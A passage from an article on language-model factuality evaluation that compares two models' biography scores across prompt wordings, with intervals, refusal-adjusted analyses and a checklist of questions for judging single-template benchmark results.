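| Mean | 61.0 | 59.6 | +1.4 | 38.6 / 35.0 | 6% / 9% |
| 95% interval across templates | 59.0 to 63.0 | 56.2 to 63.0 | −3.0 to 5.8 | | |

Model B scores three points higher with the original template, but model A scores 1.4 points higher on average across wordings. The interval for that average difference includes zero, so the main score does not establish which model is more factual. The original template is also the one with which model B writes its shortest biographies and refuses most often.

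In a secondary analysis that scores refusals as zero, model A scores higher with all five templates and leads by 3.1 points on average (0.4 to 5.9). In another, limited to the 415 people about whom both models wrote a biography with every template, A leads by 1.7 points (−2.4 to 5.8). The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of template but not from the choice of people.

### Questions to ask about a single-template result

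Most published scores come without this information. A reader can ask:

- What was the exact request, including any system prompt, and did every model receive it?
- Did the evaluator choose the request before seeing any scores, and how many others did they try?
- Is the lead larger than a change of wording might produce? A gap of one or two points between similar models usually isn't.
- How many people did each model decline to write about, and how many facts did its biographies contain?
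- Did the same version of the scorer check every model's answers against the same evidence?
- Has the request been public long enough for a developer to have trained on it?
- Does the conclusion apply only to this request, or to biographies in general?
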